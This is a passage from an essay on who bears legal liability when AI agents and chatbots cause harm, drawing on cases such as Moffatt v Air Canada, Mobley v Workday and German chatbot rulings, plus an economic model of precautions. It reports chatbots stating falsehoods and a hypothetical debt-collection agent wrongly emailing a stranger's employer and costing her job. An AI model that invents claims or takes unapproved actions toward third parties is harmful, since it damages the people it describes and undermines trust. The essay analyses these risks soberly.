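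Two lower courts held Barclays liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Lady Hale asked whether Bates was carrying on business on his own account. The bank had arranged the appointments and written the questions on the form. But it paid him a fee for each report rather than a retainer, he could refuse an examination, and he had other patients and clients. She compared him to the company that cleaned the bank's windows.

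The claimants hoped that Lord Phillips's list of reasons for vicarious liability, such as the defendant's ability to pay, would replace the old distinction between employees and independent contractors. Lady Hale would consult the list only in doubtful cases. According to CMS's *Supreme Court finds employers less likely to be vicariously liable*, the decision still allows the facts of a relationship to override what the parties wrote about it.

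### When the client pays anyway

A client is liable for choosing a contractor carelessly. A shop that hires a haulier without checking for a licence is itself negligent, so a claim against it does not depend on vicarious liability.

Clients are also liable for some inherently dangerous work by contractors. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. The photographers lit the room with burning magnesium powder and set fire to the curtains, and the company was liable to the cinema's owner. The English Court of Appeal later confined this exception to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. American courts have a similar exception for work such as blasting.

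Finally, some duties cannot be delegated. A client may hire someone to perform such a duty but remains liable if that person is careless. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council running her school would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent, because schools take charge of children who have no say in who looks after them. A carrier's duty to provide a seaworthy ship also cannot be delegated, so the carrier in *The Muncaster Castle* was liable for damage caused by nuts that a repairer had left loose.

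All three exceptions could apply to AI agents. A hospital that rents an agent to schedule urgent scans probably cannot pass its duty to patients on to the vendor, and having an agent run a chemical plant may count as dangerous work. Most office tasks would fit neither exception, so the injured person would have to show that the business selected the agent carelessly, for example by ignoring poor test results or never trying it on sample cases. Under the Restatement, the harm must also have been foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

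### Who controls a rented agent

Suppose an online furniture shop rents an AI agent to chase unpaid bills. A developer trained the model, and a vendor added instructions and tools for debt collection. The shop chooses which debts to pursue. A clerk tells the agent to try harder with a customer called Maria Lopez. The agent finds a different Maria Lopez and emails her employer to say that she is dodging her debts. She loses her job and $400,000 in earnings.

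Each company in the chain controlled part of what happened. The developer decided what the model would refuse to do, but knew nothing about the debt. The vendor let the agent email strangers without a person's approval. The shop gave the agent customer records and could have switched it off, and the clerk redirected it halfway through the task. According to *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, the instructions of companies further up the chain override the user's for safety and security reasons. The shop can therefore tell the agent what to do without fully controlling how the agent does it.

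The House of Lords considered divided control of this kind in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The stevedores told him which cargo to lift, but he worked the controls in his own way and testified that he took orders from nobody. The board remained liable as his employer. By that reasoning, the vendor looks more like the board than the shop does, because the vendor built the agent and set its working methods.

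But a crane driver is a person, and the law treats an AI agent as a tool, so a court would instead have to decide whether the shop rented a tool or bought a service. If the shop rented a tool and used it itself, it is liable for using it carelessly, as it would be with a hired van. If it bought a debt-collection service, the vendor is the contractor, and the shop can use the contractor rule. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes the second arrangement, in which the customer is the principal and the company providing the AI system is its legal agent. Even if that company exceeded its authority, the customer could become bound by approving the act afterwards.

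A person who uses an AI agent is not always its principal. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight. The agent may be helpful, but it belongs to the airline, so the traveller is a third party. In another example, a hypothetical literary agency uses AI to pitch novels to publishers. The novelist is a principal, but the novelist's legal agent is the agency. The AI system cannot be a subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests first.

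AI agents can recruit other agents. Human agents normally need their principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the debt collector had hired a second AI agent to find Lopez's employer, Kolt's work suggests that these rules would give only partial guidance, because they assume that the first agent can hold beliefs about what its principal would accept and can be held responsible for a bad choice.

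### Who would pay for the email

Four legal scholars propose different approaches to this problem. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) treats an AI system as an agent and the person or company behind it as its principal, who is strictly liable by analogy with respondeat superior. The law would borrow only the rule for employees, so the AI system would not need to become a legal person. Lopez would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. But applying respondeat superior requires knowing who the employer is. The shop fits that role best, since the agent was collecting the shop's debts, though the vendor might qualify too.

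In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes a test for identifying the employer. He worries that corporations can escape liability by automating jobs, because the rules on corporate liability were written for human staff. He would hold a corporation liable for an algorithm's wrongs, as if the algorithm were an employee, if the corporation has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The vendor and the shop both profit from the debt collector, so liability would depend on control. A shop that switches on a ready-made agent and changes nothing might not have substantial control, and would then have much the same protection as a client who hires a contractor.

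Kolt is wary of making liability depend on control. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". He also explains that AI agents are difficult to control. Employers discipline people through incentives, but incentives affect motivation, and an AI agent's mistakes are often failures of competence. For example, a bonus would not have helped the debt collector distinguish between two people named Maria Lopez.

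Monitoring has its own limits. An AI agent may act too fast and too often for people to follow, and a business that checked every decision would gain little from delegating them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in similar ways, and using them may lead people to trust the system too much. Someone must also act on the problems that monitoring finds. Kolt does see one advantage over human staff, since developers can design AI agents to keep detailed records of what they do.

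He would therefore have courts ask which company had seen the safety test results, which one could have changed the agent's design, and which one had the money and skill to take precautions or compensate the victim. For the email, that suggests the vendor, and perhaps the developer.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that developers exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over agents that supposedly act for their users. Agency law has no adequate way to deal with such a party, and Lee would adapt its existing tools rather than abandon them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the term "shadow principals" more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve.

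None of these writers discusses the Lopez email, so the table applies their reasoning to it.

| Approach | Who would probably pay Lopez | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor rule, with the vendor as contractor | The vendor if it was careless; the shop only if it was careless itself or an exception applies | Whether the vendor runs its own business |
| Lior | The shop | Whose work the agent was doing |
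| Diamantis | The vendor, the shop or both | Substantial control and benefit |
| Kolt | The vendor, and perhaps the developer | Ability to prevent the harm and to pay |
| Lee | The developer, alongside the shop | The developer's hidden influence |

Influence alone seems a weak reason to make the developer pay. A developer influences every action of every agent built on its model, including those that go wrong only because a vendor left out an approval step. Lee acknowledges that the influence is incomplete, and a court would still need a test for when it was strong enough to justify liability. Lior's approach is the easiest for Lopez, because the shop's name is on the email and she may not know who built the agent, but it is harder on a small shop that could not have changed the software.

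### Mobley v Workday

The leading American case on rented AI is a claim against the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

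Those laws mainly bind employers, and Workday was not hiring him. But the Civil Rights Act's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one, and the laws on age and disability have similar provisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to go ahead on that basis. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

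Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The company that sold the spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent, because it would have no part in the decision. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, which concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group.

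The alleged agent in the ruling is Workday, although the actuary James Li describes the ruling as treating the AI system as the employer's agent. Workday is a company that can own assets and pay damages, so the ruling is compatible with the Restatement's view that a program cannot be an agent. The ruling also differs from respondeat superior, because the statute makes the agent liable for its own part in the decision. Employers remain liable for their own discriminatory hiring practices.

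A vendor in Workday's position could answer that it is an independent contractor, since its clients cannot see how its software scores people. Chang replies that employers keep enough control to make the vendor an agent, because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract. The power to end the contract proves little, as almost any client can dismiss a contractor. Chang's better argument is based on how much the software influences hiring decisions. A vendor is an agent if its program rejects people before any human sees their files, but not if it only supplies a database. If the program makes recommendations, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters simply approve them. The publisher of a freely downloadable model would not be an agent of an employer that runs the model itself, because the publisher never agreed to act for that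 employer.

California adopted a similar approach in October 2025. Its employment regulations define an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system.

The case has grown since Lin's ruling. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged forty or over to join a nationwide claim, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday argues that the federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken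 that view, according to HR Dive.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

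Workday also contends that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. If Lin agrees, most applicants would have to sue alone over a single rejection, which few could afford. Workday would avoid most claims even if the law treats it as an agent. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated.

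### What the companies agree between themselves

Whoever the law holds liable can try to pass the loss on by contract. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone else's losses, such as damages a customer has to pay because of a vendor's software. In a disclaimer, the seller denies having promised a certain level of performance, and a liability cap limits what one party can claim from the other. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, AI providers often use their terms of service to cap liability, require arbitration and rule out class actions. Large customers can negotiate these terms. Chang notes that Workday agrees on indemnities with its more than ten thousand business customers.

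Suppose the vendor's contract with the furniture shop caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, which are $20,000. It also requires the shop to indemnify the vendor for any claim arising from the shop's use of the agent. If Lopez wins $400,000 from the shop, the shop can recover at most $20,000 from the vendor and bears the rest.

Lopez could sue the vendor instead, and the cap would not reduce her claim. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, and she neither agreed to the cap nor received anything in return. Otherwise any two companies could take away a stranger's rights by signing a document. In the crane case, the harbour board's hire contract similarly stated that the driver was the stevedores' employee. The House of Lords held that this clause could not determine which firm was liable to the injured man.

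If the vendor has to pay Lopez $400,000, it can recover the money from the shop under the indemnity. The shop therefore bears most or all of the loss whichever company she sues, although only the vendor could have built in an approval step. Economists expect companies to agree that whoever can prevent such losses most cheaply will bear them, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Some legislators have proposed voiding indemnity clauses like this one.

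Companies also use contracts to record who is responsible for what. Baker McKenzie advises businesses along the AI supply chain to document their own and others' responsibilities, because a defendant in California can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault. A contract that requires the vendor to test the agent would not bind Lopez, but she could use it as evidence that the vendor had agreed to do the testing and neglected it.

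An indemnity is worth only what the company that gives it can pay. If the vendor has paid Lopez and the shop has only $100,000 to reimburse it, the vendor bears the remaining $300,000. If Lopez can sue only the shop, she may collect no more than $100,000, unless the vendor has promised to cover the shop's losses and can afford to.

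## Whether an owner can plead that the AI acted on its own

A company with no contractor to blame may argue instead that the AI acted on its own and nobody at the company did anything wrong. Courts in Canada and Germany have rejected versions of this argument, and California has banned it by statute. But a company that cannot blame its AI may still owe nothing, because in most claims for damages the injured person must prove that someone was careless.

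### A fare to a funeral

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way tickets and applied for the discount within days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

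Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

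The airline's argument would have failed for a human agent too. If someone at its help desk had carelessly given Moffatt the same advice, Air Canada would normally have been vicariously liable.

Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees the total came to C$812.02.

He also had to find Air Canada negligent to reach that result. He held that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* points out that the airline never tried to explain how the chatbot worked or why it gave bad information, which made negligence easy to find. An airline with good test results and a record of correcting errors quickly might have had a defence. Other courts are also free to disagree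 with a small-claims tribunal.

English law starts from a similar position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, treats AI in its 2026 legal statement as having no legal personality. An English employer can therefore be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, but not for a mistake by the AI itself.

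### The clinic that could not control its chatbot

Aesthetify, a German clinic that sells beauty treatments, argued the point more fully than Air Canada had. Its website had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether the clinic's managing directors, known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. Both men are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

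A consumer association sued a clinic under unfair-competition law over false claims the clinic's chatbot had made about its directors. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided the case in May 2026, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers did not come from any human decision. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the error came from the question, the training data, missing safeguards or some combination. According to the clinic, an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no false claims about the directors.

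The court held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own conduct. Even if the chatbot was autonomous, the clinic had chosen to use it and could limit what it said. After the complaint, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter to block the German word for "specialist", which the judges took as proof that it could limit the answers. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the decisive points were that the clinic was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it.

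The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if the law had required a breach of duty. Patients considering cosmetic procedures were certain to ask about qualifications, and the clinic should have foreseen that the chatbot might invent an answer. The court did not decide whether an operator would also be responsible for a false answer that a user provoked with leading questions.

The later repair is good evidence that the clinic had some control, but weaker evidence that it could have prevented the error. Blocking a word is easy once someone has complained about it. If an AI agent can make thousands of different mistakes, its operator may be able to correct each one afterwards even if it could not have predicted it. In this case the question was so obvious that the difference hardly mattered.

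DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the Hamm and Moffatt decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The Hamm court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### Google's warning about a publisher

Google had a better argument than the clinic, because German courts have long protected search engines from liability for the content of other people's websites. A search engine normally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned that nobody could find anything on the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page might put them out of business.

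In January 2026 someone searched for a German publishing house together with the word *Betrugsmasche*, meaning "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with the search results, began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also mentioned subscription traps, debt collectors and frequent name changes. It had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies. One of its cited sources, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

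The publisher and a subsidiary applied for an injunction, and on 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of what they asked for. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the system had weighed and combined its sources and made claims that none of them contained. The court said Google had to accept responsibility for the results because it had introduced the AI system and alone had influence over its algorithms.

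The court did not extend the search engines' protection to the overviews. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court reasoned that search engines were protected because they were indispensable, whereas links already make the internet usable without an AI summary. The judges also noted that the protection would leave victims with nobody to sue. The publisher could not sue the websites behind the overview, since none of them had made the false statements. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a false claim that took some work to disprove could stay online.

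Google replied that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* says that overviews now end with a small grey warning that AI responses may include mistakes, but that this probably would not restore the protection.

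TCI Law also says that the safest way to avoid false accusations would be to stop the AI from making any negative statement about anyone, but then it could not tell a worried user that an email was probably a fraud. The court may have left Google some room to avoid this problem, because it was willing to consider a duty to check that began only when someone complained. It did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form.

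Four days later a Berlin court refused to treat AI Overviews as Google's own commercial communication. A perfume maker had objected to summaries that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations, with links to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two decisions need not conflict. The Berlin summaries stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source, whereas the Munich ones contained accusations found nowhere else. The Berlin court was also applying trademark law, where the question is whether Google used the brand names to promote its own products.

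Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could lead companies to suppress too much. This concern is reasonable for summaries that repeat their sources accurately, but less persuasive when the AI has invented the accusation, because the injured company then has no other author to sue.

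Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). The injunction is also provisional, so a full trial could end differently.

Neither German court awarded damages for the false statements. Both ordered the defendant to stop making them, and German law does not require fault for such an order. A claim for lost business would generally require proof of intent or negligence under section 823 of the German Civil Code. The decisions therefore settle whose statements they were, but a company sued for damages could still argue that it took every reasonable precaution.

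### What California's statute bars

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant cannot escape a civil claim by asserting that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) cites, as background, critical errors by self-driving vehicles, medical diagnostics and home security systems in unusual situations.

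According to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the statute applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. In the case of Maria Lopez, who lost her job because of a debt-collection email, it would cover the developer of the model, the vendor that adapted it and the furniture shop that used it. It would also cover a private person who uses an AI agent to run errands.

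The ban itself is much narrower, as Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* observes. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it did not affect, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies, according to AGORA's *California AB 316*. If Lopez sued the vendor in California, the vendor's possible arguments would fare as follows.

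| The vendor's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent decided by itself to email her employer | No | The court would not consider it |
| The employer had already decided to dismiss her | Yes, as evidence about causation | Strong, if true |
| Nobody could have foreseen harm of this kind | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability | Weak, since debt collectors often confuse people with the same name |
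| The shop's clerk gave a careless instruction | Yes, as comparative fault | May reduce what the vendor owes |
| The vendor took reasonable care | Yes | Doubtful, because it let the agent email strangers without approval |

A company that cannot plead that its AI acted autonomously can still plead that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. This may restore part of the barred defence, since the same engineers might give the same evidence for both pleas. Courts can limit this plea by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as they usually do in negligence cases. For example, a vendor could foresee that an agent with access to customer records might accuse the wrong person, even if it could not predict the exact email.

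### Why losing the defence does not mean paying

AB 316 matters most when somebody was careless. In American law, a later independent act can sometimes break the link between a defendant's carelessness and an injury. Suppose a delivery firm puts an AI agent in charge of a van without testing it, and the van hits a pedestrian. Without the statute, the firm might argue that the agent's own decision, rather than the lack of testing, caused the accident. The statute bars that argument, and would probably also stop the firm from calling the agent's conduct a frolic of its own. The pedestrian can then rely on the firm's failure to test.

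Now suppose the firm and the developer tested the agent thoroughly, monitored it and corrected the faults they found. The van then misreads a crossing because of a rare combination of low sun and a wet road. The firm does not need to blame the AI, because California's general rule makes people liable for failing to use ordinary care, and the pedestrian cannot show that anyone failed to. The claim fails for the same reason it would have failed before AB 316, unless the pedestrian can prove that the product was defective.

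A negligence claim in the United States generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a close enough legal connection to the injury, and damage. AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted on its own, which mainly concerns causation and the legal connection, so the plaintiff must still prove a breach. Making the firm liable for the AI's mistakes as it is for a driver's would require a provision that AB 316 does not contain.

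### Where jurors put the machine's share

AB 316 restricts what defendants can argue, but jurors may still blame the AI. American juries often have to divide fault by percentage, and they cannot assign any to an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on what people do with the blame they would otherwise have given the AI.

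Researchers recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. The jurors first learned a simplified version of the legal tests for fault, then divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. Next, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

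In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks (36 percent) blamed the AI in at least one case. They did so in about 40 percent of judgments on the manuscript and 37 percent on the deleted data, where the deploying company had helped cause the harm. The rates were 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the deleted data and put no separate blame on the company, which is close to what AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing.

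Three participants first gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript but disagreed once they could no longer blame the AI. The last two columns show what their answers would mean for a victim who lost $100,000, if the law deducts the victim's share of the blame and makes each defendant pay only for its own share.

| | Victim's fault | Company's fault | User's fault | AI's fault | Victim's damages | Damages collected if the user has no money |
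|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| First participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first participant shifted the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second spread it among the other parties, roughly in proportion to the blame they already had. The third blamed the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share.

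Participants had blamed the AI in 97 usable judgments. In 71 of these (73 percent), the victim, the user or both received blame that the company could have absorbed. Some of this was rescaling, as with the second participant. After allowing for rescaling, Nguyen and colleagues still found that blame had shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent).

An employer that is vicariously liable for a human employee cannot reduce its share of the fault by blaming the employee, because the law adds the employee's share to its own. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added these to get 64 percent, which passed the state's 60 percent threshold for making one defendant pay the other defendants' shares as well.

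In a third round, the researchers told the participants how their percentages would affect what each side paid or received. Some rules have sharp thresholds. In a few American states, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Participants rarely moved their answers across such a threshold, and those who did gave other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the law could make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care liable for all the damages the victim is entitled to, so that victims lose less when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay.

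The experiment is only a rough guide to real trials, because participants read short descriptions alone, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors, and the figures on shifting blame come from only 74 people. The 73 percent figure also depends on the assumption that the company should take on the AI's entire share, which the researchers use as a benchmark without fully endorsing it. Their proposal still requires a careless defendant, so it would not help a victim when everyone had been careful.

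### Defective products in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon give some of these victims another way to claim compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Nguyen and colleagues note that no American state has enacted strict liability for AI products. Justice Traynor gave the usual argument for strict liability in a 1944 California case that they quote, reasoning that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public.

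The directive leaves little room for the defence that an AI acted on its own. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn after it was sold. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

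Manufacturers still have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test depends on the most advanced knowledge available rather than on what the particular company knew. Member states can restrict this defence.

How much this defence protects AI developers will depend on how courts describe the defect. Language models are well known to invent facts, so a developer could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the tendency. But it might claim that no existing test could have found the flaw that made a model misread one kind of crossing. A court that accepted this narrower description would excuse the developer for failures that current tests cannot detect. A developer that keeps control of the model through updates would find the defence harder to establish, because it takes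 account of what became discoverable later.

The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Lopez could not rely on the directive because her lost earnings came from a damaged reputation rather than an injury, and Hugging Face could not because it is a company. Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, so a firm that only deploys an AI agent would usually be outside the directive unless it had substantially modified the product.

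### Harm without provable carelessness

In the first of the two remaining kinds of case, somebody was careless but the victim cannot prove it. The German clinic argued that nobody could tell which of several possible causes had produced its chatbot's false answer. This argument did not help it against an injunction, but it might have defeated a claim for damages if the victim had to trace the error to a particular failure. Tracing an error can be hard because several companies may have shaped the AI agent, and they usually hold the records.

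The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claimants who have to prove negligence therefore depend on each country's rules of evidence.

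In the other kind of case, better evidence would only confirm that everyone took reasonable care. The law often leaves the victim to bear such losses, and a defender of negligence law might see no reason to treat AI differently.

But if one of the shop's employees had carelessly sent the email about Lopez, the shop would have been vicariously liable. Because an AI agent sent it, she has to find a careless decision by the developer, the vendor or the shop. That will get harder as those companies get better at testing and supervision, even if their agents still make mistakes that would legally count as careless if a person made them.

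## How each liability rule changes spending on alignment

A rule that leaves some losses with victims may still be good if it leads companies to take the right precautions. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the standard economic model for testing this. A company spends *x* on care, which reduces the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*). An accident does harm *L*. The total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, and the best level of care minimizes this total. Beyond that level, another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

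The company instead minimizes the sum of *x*, its spending on care, and the damages it expects to pay. If those damages are less than the expected harm, it may spend too little. For an AI agent, care includes the developer's work on alignment. It also includes the deployer's testing and oversight, which are easier to begin with.

### A payroll company's choices

Suppose a payroll company plans to use an AI agent to answer employers' questions for a year. One serious mistake would expose workers' bank details to criminals and cost the workers $10 million. The company can test the agent before deployment, monitor what it sends out, and have staff review its riskier messages. All the figures are invented.

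| Precautions | Cost | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Testing | $100,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $300,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Testing, monitoring and human review | $450,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $550,000 |

Testing costs $100,000 and prevents $500,000 of expected harm. Monitoring costs another $200,000 and prevents $300,000. Human review would cost $150,000 but prevent only a further $100,000 of harm, so the best choice is testing and monitoring.

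Assume for now that the workers can trace any leak to the company and that the company can pay. The next table shows the company's spending on precautions plus the damages it would expect to pay, in thousands of dollars. The company picks the cheapest option in each row.

| Rule | No precautions | Testing | Testing and monitoring | Human review as well | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
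| Full exemption | 0 | 100 | 300 | 450 | None |
| Strict liability | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 550 | Testing and monitoring |
| Exemption for operating errors after diligent preparation | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 450 | Testing |
| Negligence, if courts can verify testing and monitoring | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 450 | Testing and monitoring |
| Negligence, if courts can verify only testing | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 450 | Testing |
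| Strict liability capped at $3 million | 300 | 250 | 360 | 480 | Testing |
| Strict liability capped at $1 million | 100 | 150 | 320 | 460 | None |

Strict liability makes the company's costs the same as society's, so the company chooses the precautions that are best for society. Under full exemption, the company pays for any precautions it takes and gains nothing from them.

The exemption for operating errors resembles the nautical-fault rule. A company that has prepared its agent properly is excused for later errors, so it pays for testing but not for monitoring. Leaving out monitoring saves the company $200,000 and adds $300,000 to the workers' expected losses. Courts could treat a monitoring system as part of the preparation, much as English judges made the passage plan part of seaworthiness, but someone would still have to respond to the system's alerts during the year.

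A negligence rule works as well as strict liability here if courts can tell whether the company monitored the agent. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, warn that courts judge installed equipment more reliably than human effort. A company can produce a test report years later, but it is hard to prove how closely somebody watched a screen one afternoon. Automated monitors that keep logs would make monitoring easier to prove, so negligence may work better for AI agents than for employees.

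A cap reduces precautions unless it is quite high. The company pays for testing only if the cap is above $2 million, and for monitoring only if the cap is above about $6.7 million. Raising the cap from $3 million to $6 million would give victims more money without changing what the company does. Damages can also be too high. If the company expected to pay more than $15 million for a $10 million leak, it would add human review that costs more than it saves.

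The risk of losing customers can also push companies to spend on alignment. In April 2025 a support chatbot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, invented a rule that customers could use only one device per subscription. Many cancelled, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), and the chief executive apologised and issued refunds. If a leak would cost the payroll company $3 million in lost business, the company would pay for testing even if it were fully exempt from liability. But the workers whose bank details leak are not its customers, and the employers who are its customers may never learn where the criminals got the details.

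Real firms may not calculate so neatly. When American employers became liable for more workplace accidents, deaths from machinery fell, but deaths in coal mines rose.

### Whether to use the agent at all

Besides choosing precautions, the company decides whether and how much to use the agent, which economists call its activity level. Suppose the agent is worth $400,000 a year to the company before it pays for precautions or damages. If using the agent costs society $500,000 even with the best precautions, the company should not use it.

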